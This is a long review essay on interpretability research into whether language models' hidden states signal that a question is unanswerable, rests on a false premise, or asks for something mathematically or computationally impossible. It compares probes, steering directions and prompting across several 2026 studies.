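Lavi and colleagues, who published their study in March 2026, looked for the signal in earlier layers of two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. They used the same three datasets and added RepLiQA, whose documents contain material that isn't on the web, so a model can't answer from memory. Each dataset supplied 4,000 questions, half of them unanswerable. The method has four steps:

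1. Compute the difference of means for every layer ℓ and for each token position p between the end of the question and the start of the reply. This gives a set of candidate directions v(ℓ, p).
2. Add each candidate to the model's hidden state on a separate set of questions, and measure how much more likely the model becomes to abstain. The prompt tells the model to reply "unanswerable" when the passage lacks the answer, so the measure is the average of log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability that the reply starts with the token "un". Keep the candidate with the highest score.
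3. Score each new question by the projection h · v̂, where h is its hidden state at the chosen layer and position, and v̂ is the chosen direction scaled to length 1.
4. Call the question unanswerable if the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the one that comes closest, on the separate set, to catching every unanswerable question with no false alarms.

In the second step, increasing p from 10% to 50% would raise the score from −2.2 to 0. The best-performing direction came from layer 16 of 32 in Llama and from layer 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma, so the signal is present well before the model produces a word.

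Lavi and colleagues compared the direction with the models' own replies and with a logistic regression classifier trained on hidden states. The scores below are macro-average F1, the mean of the F1 scores for unanswerable and answerable questions. Labelling every question unanswerable would score 33. Each cell gives Llama's score, then Gemma's.

| Dataset | Replies, plain prompt | Replies, prompt inviting abstention | Direction | Trained classifier |
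|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 59.7 / 55.7 | 75.9 / 80.3 | 82.7 / 84.2 | 83.6 / 85.9 |
| RepLiQA | 48.4 / 42.0 | 68.1 / 62.3 | 96.4 / 89.0 | 98.1 / 98.0 |
| NQ | 68.9 / 75.3 | 75.1 / 80.8 | 78.6 / 80.6 | 81.4 / 83.2 |
| MuSiQue | 76.1 / 70.0 | 69.6 / 79.2 | 77.1 / 75.9 | 83.0 / 83.8 |

The direction scored close to the trained classifier on most datasets and always beat the replies to the plain prompt. But when the prompt invited Gemma to abstain, its replies matched the direction on NQ and beat it by three points on MuSiQue, so Lavi and colleagues' conclusion that the direction outperforms prompting doesn't hold in every case. On MuSiQue, the invitation raised Llama's abstentions on unanswerable questions from 69% to 89%, but Llama also declined so many answerable questions that its overall score fell.

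The gap between hidden states and replies is by far the largest on RepLiQA. Lavi and colleagues did not test a surface baseline on these datasets, so some of the gap could come from how people wrote RepLiQA's questions. That can't explain the whole gap, because the direction computed from SQuAD scored 91.7 on RepLiQA in Llama and 87.8 in Gemma.

### The right ranking with the wrong threshold

When Lavi and colleagues moved the trained classifier to a new dataset, the share of unanswerable questions it caught fell by 30 points on average, compared with 7 points for the direction. But part of the direction's advantage came from flagging too many questions as unanswerable. In Llama, the direction from SQuAD caught 98% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions but also flagged 84% of the answerable ones. After Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold using labelled MuSiQue questions, it caught 77% of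 the unanswerable questions and flagged 23% of the answerable ones. So the direction separated the two kinds of question fairly well, but MuSiQue needed a different threshold from SQuAD.

When the threshold was reset for each dataset, a direction computed from another dataset scored on average only 2.6 points below one computed from the dataset itself. It also significantly outperformed the classifier in 11 of 12 transfers between datasets for Llama and 10 of 12 for Gemma. The comparison is fairer without this adjustment, because the classifier didn't receive it. The direction was then significantly better in 7 of 12 transfers for each model.

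The same directions carried over less well to questions without passages. After a threshold reset, they reached an F1 of 71 to 79 on SelfAware but only 59 to 62 on the false-premise questions in CREPE. Wagner's word-based classifier also did well on SelfAware.

A method that needed no labelled questions might avoid the threshold problem. In *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024) measured how much a passage reduced the model's uncertainty in predicting the words of the question at each layer, then added up the reductions. A low total suggests that the passage has little to do with the question. In their example, a story about a fish called Asta doesn't say whether the characters were excited. The model correctly judged that this question was unanswerable, but got it wrong when asked the question itself, even when told that it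 could say it didn't know.

This score also has a threshold problem, because changing the prompt moved it far more than changing the question did. With no instructions, the question about excitement scored −7.7 and an answerable question about the fish's name scored −6.8. When the prompt asked whether each question was answerable, they scored −0.4 and 0.2. Another approach that needs no labelled unanswerable questions measures how far a hidden state lies from those of answerable questions. *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (2026) reports that this approach worked for structured maths prompts but not for factual ones.

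### Adding and subtracting the direction

Lavi and colleagues also used the direction to steer the models. When they added it at a strength of 2, the models abstained on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions and 95.2% of the answerable ones, averaged across datasets. When they subtracted it at the same strength, abstention fell to 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction strongly affects abstention, but adding it makes a model decline almost every question and does not help it tell the two kinds apart.

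This effect is unsurprising, since Lavi and colleagues had chosen the direction for its power to produce abstention. The size of the push also makes it hard to tell what happens in ordinary use. They describe a push of 2 along a direction of length 1, but Gemma's thresholds along that direction range from about 14,000 to 40,000, so a push that small could hardly have changed anything. They probably multiplied the full difference between the two averages by 2, which would make the push twice the usual gap between answerable and unanswerable questions. Che and Li's test of the familiarity signal, by contrast, used values that occur naturally. Lavi and colleagues also did not compare their push with a random one of the same size.

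The direction seems to capture the model's recognition that a question is unanswerable, and not only its decision to abstain. That decision could affect the hidden states, because they come from a prompt that invites abstention and from the tokens just before the reply, when the model may be about to write "unanswerable". But if the direction captured only the decision, it would match the replies, and on RepLiQA it often didn't. It flagged 96% of the unanswerable questions in Llama, which abstained on 42% of them under the same prompt. Llama therefore answered at least 54% of RepLiQA's unanswerable questions despite the direction flagging them.

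### Wrong labels in the benchmarks

Lavi and colleagues read 100 questions that the direction had misclassified, half from SQuAD and half from NQ. They attributed 53 of the errors to the direction. In another 26 the benchmark's label was wrong, and the rest involved garbled questions, missing titles or answers that the passage gave in an unclear context. For example, NQ labels a question about where in the body the ileum is as unanswerable, although the passage explains that it is the third and final part of the small intestine.

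Of the 26 wrong labels, 18 were in NQ. Such mistakes are likely there because the researchers built its unanswerable questions using a similar paragraph from the same article, which will sometimes contain the answer too. The 26% applies only to the errors they read, not to the benchmarks as a whole. But classifications based on the direction differed from about a fifth of NQ's labels, and if the sample is typical, about a third of those labels were wrong. At least 7% of NQ's questions would then be mislabelled, enough to make small differences between methods on this dataset meaningless.

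### From one dataset to another, and into conversation

In October 2026, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues tested how well probes transfer between different reasons for unanswerability in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They used six models of 8 to 31 billion parameters and six datasets. Two datasets contain maths problems with missing information, two pair questions with passages (SQuAD and MuSiQue), and two contain questions that nobody can answer.

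Probes transferred well between datasets when the reason questions were unanswerable stayed the same. A probe trained on one maths dataset had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 on the other, depending on the model and which dataset was used for training. The range for the two passage datasets was 0.77 to 0.90. Probes trained on questions that nobody can answer did poorly on maths. This might mean that models represent missing information and unknowable facts differently, but Kamiński and colleagues leave the question open. The contrast shrank when they controlled for vocabulary, and it varied with the layer they used.

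They then tried the probes on 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task one piece at a time. In one, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, gives a quarter away and sells the rest at $2 each, and the model has to work out how much she raises. The task becomes answerable only when the user has supplied all four facts. Probes trained on single questions did badly, indicating in 74% to 98% of the conversations that the model had enough information before it did.

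Probes trained on the conversations reached an AUROC of about 0.93, largely because later turns are more likely to be answerable. How far through the conversation a turn came predicted answerability just as well on its own. When Kamiński and colleagues compared only turns with the same turn number, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81, and a classifier that used only the words of the user's messages reached 0.79. The hidden states contain information about answerability, but there is no sign that the probes detect anything beyond what is in the text.

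Kamiński and colleagues also used the probe as a gate. Whenever it indicated that information was missing, they added an instruction to ask the user a question, and a simulated user replied with the relevant fact. In the muffin conversation, the gate fired on the first two turns but missed the third. The model answered $144, then corrected this to $108 when it learned about the muffins Maria had given away. These are the shares of conversations that ended in success:

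| Method | Qwen3.5 | Granite 4.1 | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Gate that fires at random | 51.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 58.4% |
| Probe gate | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Gate that uses the true labels | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Restating the earlier information | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |

The probe gate was much better than asking at random, but it helped significantly in only two of the four models and made Qwen worse. Better recognition would have helped little, since a gate with perfect labels did little better. Answering too early did fairly little harm, because the models usually corrected themselves once the missing facts arrived. Restating what the user had already said worked better than the gate in three models and about equally well in Ministral.

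On single questions, the gate raised correct behaviour by 15 to 21 points but did 5 to 9 points worse than a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary. The threshold again caused the shortfall. In the two models Kamiński and colleagues examined for this, the gate fired on nearly all the maths problems and on none of the SQuAD questions.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe that works on passages may detect information that the model does not use. The erasure and steering experiments both suggest that answerability affects replies, but neither controlled for the general effects of disturbing a model. Kamiński and colleagues planned a steering test but did not run it, so their results show only that the information is present. Du and Hu's test on impossible maths and code is stricter because it compares their steering with steering in random directions.

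The probe may also detect little that is specific to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained classifiers on models' hidden states to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. On standard tests, classifiers that used the model's own states did no better than those that used another model's. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. Such a result would be less of a problem for passages, because whether a passage contains an answer does not depend on which model reads it. But that also means a high probe score is evidence that the model has processed the text well, not that it has private knowledge of its own limits.

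The most direct challenge comes from a paper that first argued the opposite. In the earlier version, *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from that for right ones, then chose the multiple-choice option furthest along the resulting direction. This raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on a set of science questions from 44.4% to 66.5%. In the current version, retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, they tested 12 models, and the direction scored below the model's own output in all 36 comparisons on knowledge questions. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions.

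The earlier version had measured the model's own choice by the probability of each option's text. That probability reflects the option's wording as well as the model's preference, so it may have made the model's output look worse than it was. Other work also finds that hidden states add little to error prediction. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to signals from the output raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), they improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt.

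These three studies concern whether an answer is correct, not whether the question has one. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* points out that correctness depends on the world, so a model need not represent it, whereas the model decides whether to refuse and must encode that decision somewhere. Answerability from a passage falls between the two, because the model does not decide it but it depends only on text the model has just processed. We should therefore expect hidden states to carry more information about answerability than about whether a remembered fact is correct.

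Even so, "mostly not" fairly describes some of the passage results. Once a prompt invited abstention, Flan-T5's replies identified unanswerable questions about as well as its probe did, and Gemma's did as well as Lavi and colleagues' direction on two of four datasets. Llama's answers on RepLiQA are the clearest exception, because Llama gave them after being told to abstain when the passage lacked the answer.

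## False premises: confidence, direct questions and hidden states compared

A model can find a gap in a passage by comparing the question with the passage, since both are in its prompt. To catch a false premise, it has to compare the question with what it learned in training. For instance, someone on Reddit asked how power plants store current. They don't, because the grid balances supply and demand in real time, but the wording of the question doesn't reveal the error.

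A model that detects a false premise might answer less confidently, object when asked about the question, or carry a signal in its hidden states. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (July 2026), Wagner tested five open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters for all three signs on the same questions.

### Right, wrong and unanswerable

Wagner's first test used SelfAware, a dataset that Yin, Sun and colleagues introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). One of its unanswerable questions is "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" Each model had to answer up to 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions in a few words. Wagner sorted the questions into three groups: answerable ones the model got right, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones. The models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right.

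To measure confidence, Wagner used the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer and how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens. The hidden states came from the last token of the prompt. Wagner trained the same kind of simple classifier on each source, once to separate right answers from wrong ones and once to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. These are the AUROCs:

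| Source and task | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, right or wrong | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Confidence, answerable or not | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden states, right or wrong | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden states, answerable or not | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The average scores of the three groups show why the two sources differ. These are for Gemma, in standard deviations:

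| Score | Right | Wrong | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability, from hidden states | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Confidence drops when a model assigns similar probabilities to several continuations, as when it has only partly learned a name. Confidence is therefore a fair guide to whether the model's answer is right. But it can be just as low for an unanswerable question as for a hard factual one, so a confidence threshold can't separate the two.

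The unanswerable group also includes questions that the model handled well. If it replied that nobody knows, it may have done so with high confidence. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that one small Qwen model's refusals were fluent, high-probability text. Some of the overlap in confidence may therefore come from good replies.

The answerability score groups questions answered correctly with those answered incorrectly, but this may be because both were labelled "answerable" in training. Wagner checked this by leaving the incorrectly answered questions out of the training data. The new classifier still separated them from the unanswerable questions, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98, so the grouping doesn't come from the labels. But the correctly and incorrectly answered questions also share their sources, while the unanswerable ones come from elsewhere, so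 a classifier that only detected the source would pass this check too.

If the two signals are separate, a system could answer only when both are high enough. Wagner tried this with Llama, allowing it to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and give at most half of its wrong answers. In the final test, using both thresholds kept 12 of the 16 correct answers, compared with 5 for confidence alone. A single score combining the two signals kept 13. The samples are tiny, but the results fit the idea that confidence alone misses useful information.

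### How much the wording gives away

Yin and colleagues collected their unanswerable questions from sites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. They took their answerable questions from three existing question-answering datasets, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. The two sets still differed in style, and Wagner's word-based classifier reached the AUROC of 0.87 mentioned earlier.

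That is easy to believe, because when Yin and colleagues read 100 of the unanswerable questions, they classed half as philosophical or purely a matter of taste. A question about whether you would rather go into space or explore the deep sea doesn't look like a trivia question, and detecting that difference could account for most of a probe's 0.99.

The same goes for direct self-assessment. Wagner asked each model "Can you correctly answer the following question?" and used the probability of "yes" as a score. The AUROC was 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models. Even Gemma's score is about what the questions' wording alone would give.

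There is some evidence that the hidden states contain more than this. Wagner applied a probe trained on Gemma's SelfAware states to questions about invented and real countries, which look nothing like the SelfAware questions. It reached 0.76, and a probe trained on the country questions reached 0.64 on SelfAware. These results come from only one model, and both figures are far below 0.98.

Confidence also did well on the country questions, scoring 0.90, because the model's confidence dropped when a question used an invented name. Confidence can therefore be a useful guide to answerability, but it fails when a model answers an unanswerable question fluently.

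Models of similar size can differ greatly in how often they invent answers to questions with false premises, such as questions about something that doesn't exist. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a model built to run on a user's device invented answers to 69% of 110 such questions, compared with about 26% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. The on-device model wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 sound questions.

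### Real questions with false premises

Few SelfAware questions have a false premise in the ordinary sense, so Wagner turned to *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022), a dataset built to study false premises. Its questions, including the one about power plants, come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Two annotators read each question with its most upvoted comment and decided whether the comment corrected a false premise, and a third settled disagreements. About a quarter of the questions had a false premise. Because the sound and faulty questions come from the same forum, their wording reveals much less about which are faulty than it does in SelfAware.

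Wagner gave the models 500 sound questions and 500 with false premises. The AUROCs for telling them apart were:

| Signal | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, trained classifier | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Asked if it can answer correctly | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Asked if its own answer is true | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
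| Asked if the premise is false | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Words of the question only | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Hidden states, trained classifier | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Hidden states, difference of means | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Hidden states, probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Confidence was nearly useless for detecting false premises, because the models answered those questions about as confidently as sound ones. In four models, asking directly about the premise worked slightly better than relying on the words of the question. When asked, Qwen2.5-3B did worse than guessing because it called nearly every question sound.

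The hidden states did best, and the simple difference of means beat the trained classifier in every model. This may be because the classifier has to fit thousands of weights to a few hundred questions. The hidden states came from prompts that only asked for an answer, so some information about the false premise was present even though nobody had asked about it. This points to a routing failure in at least some cases.

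But the signal is too weak to be of much use. Wagner used it to set a threshold meant to let through at most 15% of the questions with false premises. In the final test, the threshold let through only 9% to 27% of the sound questions, depending on the model. A user would have to lose most ordinary answers to avoid most of the bad ones. If the hidden states contain no stronger signal, many of the models' failures on CREPE are probably encoding failures, or cases where a small model doesn't know the relevant fact.

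The comparison with the words alone may make the hidden states look more informative than they are, because counting words is a crude way to read a question. Yu and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, on the questions without any comments, and it reached a macro-average F1 of 66.9, compared with 47.8 for random guessing. F1 and AUROC aren't directly comparable, but the question's text clearly contains more clues than a word count picks up. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* makes a stricter comparison, between each probe and the best of four classifiers that use only features of the question.

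On the other hand, the labels may limit how well the hidden states can score. In Yu and colleagues' study, people who classified the questions by searching the web scored only 70.9 without the upvoted comment, compared with 85.1 when they had it. In a sample of 44 errors made without the comment, 43% came from an ambiguous question or from disagreement about whether the premise was worth correcting. Since people often can't reproduce the labels, we shouldn't expect any signal to score close to 1.0 on them.

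### Do models recognise a false premise when asked?

Results on CREPE cast doubt on whether the know-act gap is really a gap between knowing and acting. On FaultyScience, models recognised 75% to 95% of faulty questions when asked to judge them, but there were no sound questions for comparison. On CREPE, which includes sound questions, the models in Wagner's study were not much better than chance at judging premises. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average probability of 93% of being sound, and gave questions with false premises 84%. If a model can barely tell the two kinds apart when asked, its invented answers can't be explained by saying that it recognised the problem and ignored it.

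The FaultyScience result may still be right. Wagner's models are smaller than the ones tested there and had to reply yes or no without reasoning. The questions also differ, since catching a false premise about power plants requires a fact that a small model may lack.

Newer and larger models can do much better on problems they can check by calculation. When Yang and Wang added an instruction to check the problem statement, five Anthropic models rejected 43 of 45 flawed engineering problems. As we saw earlier, several recent models did this while rejecting few or no sound problems. So the weak results on CREPE may not hold for current models and may be specific to premises that a model has to check from memory.

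It is also unclear whether the hidden states contain more information about false premises than the models' replies do. The probes trained on CREPE learned from hundreds of labelled questions, while the models judged each premise without any examples. The probe trained on SelfAware saw no CREPE labels, and it scored 0.65 to 0.70, close to the scores from asking four of the five models directly. Some of the CREPE probes' advantage may therefore come from learning what CREPE's annotators count as a false premise. Nobody seems to have checked whether another model's hidden states would work just as well on CREPE, as Ashuach and colleagues found for predicting correctness.

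Wagner didn't test whether the models use the signal. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* ran a related test on Minerva-7B, with falsehoods planted in the prompt. A probe detected true statements with 77% accuracy, but removing its direction from the hidden states corrected none of 25 answers in which the model had gone along with a falsehood. Removing a direction associated with the false word itself corrected 11 of them. The paper takes this as evidence that a readable signal may have no influence on the reply. However, there is little reason to expect that removing a signal for truth would make a model more truthful, so the failure to correct any answers is not very surprising, even if the model does use that signal.

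### Telling a model to check the premise

Wagner then tried to fix the problem with a new prompt, instructing the model to briefly point out any false assumption in the question instead of answering. The test used 120 sound and 120 faulty CREPE questions that the probe hadn't seen in training.

With the original prompt, Llama 3.1 8B never explicitly challenged a premise. This result may exaggerate the problem, because the prompt asked for a few words, replies were limited to 24 tokens, and only an explicit denial counted as a challenge. With the new prompt, Llama challenged most of the false premises but also more than half of the sound questions. In one case, it wrongly objected that Neosporin is not an antibiotic.

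Wagner also tried using the probe to decide when to add the instruction. When the probe predicted a false premise from the hidden state, the model got the prompt that told it to check. Otherwise it got the original prompt. At the threshold Wagner used, 35% of the questions got the checking prompt. As a control, Wagner gave the checking prompt to a random 35% of the questions.

| When the model gets the checking prompt | Llama, false premises challenged | Llama, sound questions challenged | Qwen2.5-7B, false premises challenged | Qwen2.5-7B, sound questions challenged |
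|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| At random, 35% of the time | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| When the probe flags the question | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

Wagner writes that the probe roughly triples the precision of the challenges, but this overstates the gain. For Llama, the number of correct challenges per false one rose from 1.3 to 3. Precision in the usual sense, the share of challenges aimed at a false premise, rose from 56% to 75%. The improvement is still real, and the random control shows that it doesn't come just from checking less often.

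The probe would look less impressive in ordinary use. Suppose 130 of 1,000 questions have a false premise. With the probe, Llama would challenge about 55 of them, but also 122 of the 870 sound questions, so more than two-thirds of its challenges would still be mistaken.

A model that challenges a false premise also has to identify the error correctly. Wagner used an automatic check to compare the models' objections with CREPE's own corrections. Only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises passed. The check will have rejected some good corrections because they used different words, but other failed challenges were new errors, in which Llama invented an objection instead of an answer.

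The figure of 130 in 1,000 comes from Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. They read 100 questions from real ChatGPT conversations and found a false premise in about 13%. They also tested premise-checking methods on four benchmarks, including CREPE. The methods that caught more false premises usually also flagged more sound questions.

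The problem isn't limited to small models. Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash individual premises from questions about cancer and asked whether each was true. It rejected 93 of 100 false premises, but also 78 of 116 true ones, and 91 of the true ones when it reasoned first. It did much better on simple facts from Wikidata, where it rejected 92% of the false premises and accepted 74% of the true ones. The model seems to reject claims it can't confirm, which works badly in specialised subjects.

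Small changes to the set-up can greatly change how often a model objects to a question. When Gemini was asked to check cancer questions for false assumptions before answering, without any sources, it flatly disputed 94% of those with no false premise. With web search, it disputed only 1% of them, but the share of false premises it fully corrected fell from 92% to 28%. Wagner's models tended to call questions sound when asked for a yes or no, then disputed many of them when told to point out errors. In both studies, the models' willingness to object changed much more than their ability to tell good questions from bad ones.

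Wang and colleagues weighted their results by the 13% estimate and concluded that letting the model answer normally is best. I am cautious about this conclusion because their score for sound questions measures whether the model disputed the question, not whether it answered correctly. The conclusion also assumes that an unnecessary objection is about as bad as a missed falsehood, which seems wrong for medical questions.

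Another fairly promising method came from Wang and colleagues, who used an automatic procedure to improve Gemini's prompt, scoring it on both sound and faulty questions. Without sources, the share of false cancer premises that the model fully corrected rose from 29% to 50%, while the share of sound questions it answered without expressing any doubt fell only from 100% to 96%. On their weighted measure, the improved prompt scored about the same as answering normally. So Gemini could detect some of the false premises it usually left uncorrected, as long as the prompt didn't encourage it to object to everything.

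### A missing price and an invented one

Checking may also depend on whether the question contains details the model can use to produce an answer, as we saw in Madiraju's October 2026 study of invented premises. When the problem about Jones had only a birthplace added, a model replied that it contained no financial information. The model did give an answer when the addition was an invented price of $3, which it multiplied by 14 items to get $42.

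Each of the four models saw 150 problems with a useless premise and the same 150 with a usable one. Madiraju ran the whole test twice, once with premises about a person in the problem and once with premises about somebody new. These are the results for a person in the problem:

| Model | Called unanswerable, useless premise | Called unanswerable, usable premise | Gave an answer, useless premise | Gave an answer, usable premise |
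|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma 4, 26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

A reply could count as both, for example by saying that the total was unknown and then giving one. All the differences were statistically significant, and the results for a new person were similar. The scoring relied on matching phrases, and Madiraju checked only 40 replies by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

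The models may have treated the price as a supposition, which would not be a mistake. This resembles what linguists call accommodation, in which a listener adjusts to what the speaker takes for granted, even if it is false. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) notes that how readily people do this depends on the context and the plausibility of the claim.

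Madiraju accepts that the main experiment can't rule out this explanation, but it fits the questions in CREPE less well. Someone who asks how power plants store current wants to know how the plants really work, and isn't asking the model to imagine that they store it.

Some of Madiraju's other results are also harder to explain as supposition. When the premises were about a passage, models sometimes claimed that the passage contained the invented fact. Madiraju also changed a number partway through the small Gemma model's working to one that contradicted the problem. When the change came late, the model recovered the correct answer 35% of the time, compared with 98% when the number was missing instead. It pointed out the wrong number in only about a third of cases.

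The pattern doesn't hold for every model. Madiraju also compared asking for a missing fact with stating it as a premise. With passages from SQuAD, the small Gemma model called the question unanswerable 95% of the time when the fact was asked for and 53% when it was stated as a premise. The two Qwen models did so at least 94% of the time in both cases. Madiraju calls the Qwen results uninformative because the scores were already near the maximum, but a usable premise could still have lowered them, and at least on these questions it didn't.

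The results were different again when models had to judge a finished solution. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma model rejected 29% of the solutions with an invented fact and 5% of those with a missing step, although Madiraju had expected models to be more lenient towards invented facts. The model rejected only 2% of the intact solutions, so it wasn't objecting at random. It had accepted many invented premises when it had to produce an answer.

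## Impossible maths and code: recognition without abstention

People can disagree about whether a question on Reddit has a false premise worth correcting, but cot(−540°) is undefined by the rules of mathematics. Changing the angle to −495° makes the question answerable, and the answer is 1. Likewise, `(1).startswith("1")` raises an error in Python, but putting the first 1 in quotation marks gives `("1").startswith("1")`, which returns True. Because the questions in each pair are so similar, topic and phrasing are little help in telling which one is impossible.

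In August 2026, Du and Hu used such pairs to look for a routing failure. They built 800 pairs of maths prompts in 16 categories and 800 pairs of Python prompts in eight. A language model wrote the prompts, and scripts removed duplicates and checked that each Python expression returned a value or failed as intended. Du and Hu excluded questions that were merely hard, and debatable ones such as the value of 0⁰. They matched prompt lengths, so that a classifier given only the length had an AUROC of 0.498.

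### Removing what answerable prompts share

Much of the variation in a model's hidden states reflects the topic, notation and phrasing of a question and has nothing to do with whether it has an answer. Du and Hu remove some of this variation before they compare the two groups:

1. Record the hidden state h(x) at the last token of each prompt x, at one layer for each model.
2. Find the 100 directions along which the states of answerable training prompts vary most, and remove that part of every state. If V is a matrix with these directions as its columns, what remains is r(x) = h(x) − VVᵀh(x).
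3. Subtract the average r for answerable prompts from the average r for impossible ones, and scale the result to length 1. This is the impossibility direction, d.
4. Score each new prompt by the cosine of the angle between r(x) and d, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose a state had only three numbers, and answerable prompts differed mainly in the first. A new prompt with the state (9, 3, 4) would become (0, 3, 4), which has length 5. If d were (0, 0, 1), the prompt's score would be 4/5, or 0.8.

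The average AUROC was 0.939 across both domains and 11 models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, with the 22 results ranging from 0.841 to 0.993. Skipping the second step lowered the average only to 0.907. Du and Hu also tried a more flexible linear classifier on four combinations of model and domain, and it did about as well without that step. The signal is therefore fairly easy to find with labelled examples, but the best of four methods that didn't use labels reached only 0.675.

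The direction detects more than difficulty. When Du and Hu used it to separate hard answerable problems from easy ones, the AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.96 for separating impossible problems from answerable ones. Problem length could still matter on other datasets. In a set of school maths problems with missing information, length alone nearly separated impossible from answerable problems, but the method still reached 0.799 on a subset where length didn't help.

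### What the direction detects

These averages combine categories with very different results. The figures below are calculated from Du and Hu's results and averaged over the eight models for which they give a breakdown.

| Category | Example of an impossible prompt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of a negative number | √−9 in the real numbers | 1.00 |
| Common divisor with an irrational number | gcd(6, π) | 1.00 |
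| Division by zero | 84 ÷ 0 | 0.99 |
| Undefined name in Python | `undef + 1` | 0.99 |
| Index or key out of range in Python | `[1,2,3][10]` | 0.83 |
| Method that the object lacks in Python | `(5).append(1)` | 0.77 |
| Undefined trigonometric value | tan(π/2) | 0.77 |
| Inverse of a matrix that has none | rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) | 0.77 |

The direction works almost perfectly where a single symbol, such as a minus sign under a root, probably shows that the question is impossible. It does much worse where the model has to work out, for example, whether a matrix has an inverse. Both of the paper's opening examples, cot(−540°) and `(1).startswith("1")`, belong to categories near the bottom of the table. For questions like these, an encoding failure could still plausibly explain many of the invented answers. However, a direction fitted to one category might detect a signal that the shared one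 misses.

Du and Hu also don't report a baseline that uses only the words and symbols in the prompt. Such a baseline could do well on division by zero, so some of the 0.939 may reflect symbols rather than a general signal that no answer exists. But the direction doesn't depend entirely on one domain's notation, because moving it between maths and code lowered AUROC by only 0.08 on average. Du and Hu take this drop as evidence against a single direction for all unanswerable questions. I think it is at least as notable that so much of the signal carried over, though both domains include division by zero and roots of negative numbers.

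### The comparison with refusing harmful requests

Du and Hu investigated why models would still answer a question they represent as impossible, looking for an explanation in the training that teaches models to decline harmful requests. Earlier research had linked such refusals to a single direction, the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. If models declined impossible questions in the same way, this direction and the impossibility direction should have a cosine near 1.

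The average cosine was 0.087, and none of the 22 values exceeded 0.130. These overlaps are small, though larger than those between random directions. They are this small only when the variation that answerable prompts share is removed. When both directions keep it, the average rises to 0.24 and one value reaches 0.78. Du and Hu attribute most of this extra overlap to shared features such as topic and format. That is reasonable, but the model's later layers use the whole hidden state, so the shared part could still affect the reply.

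More importantly, refusing a harmful request is a poor comparison for answering cot(−540°), because the right reply is "undefined", which a model can give without refusing anything. In samples of about 50 impossible prompts per model and domain, four models noted the problem in 31% to 58% of cases, but never with an explicit refusal such as "I cannot answer". A low overlap with the refusal direction shows that models don't treat impossible sums like harmful requests, but it doesn't show which mechanism should produce the right reply, or that this mechanism is disconnected from recognition.

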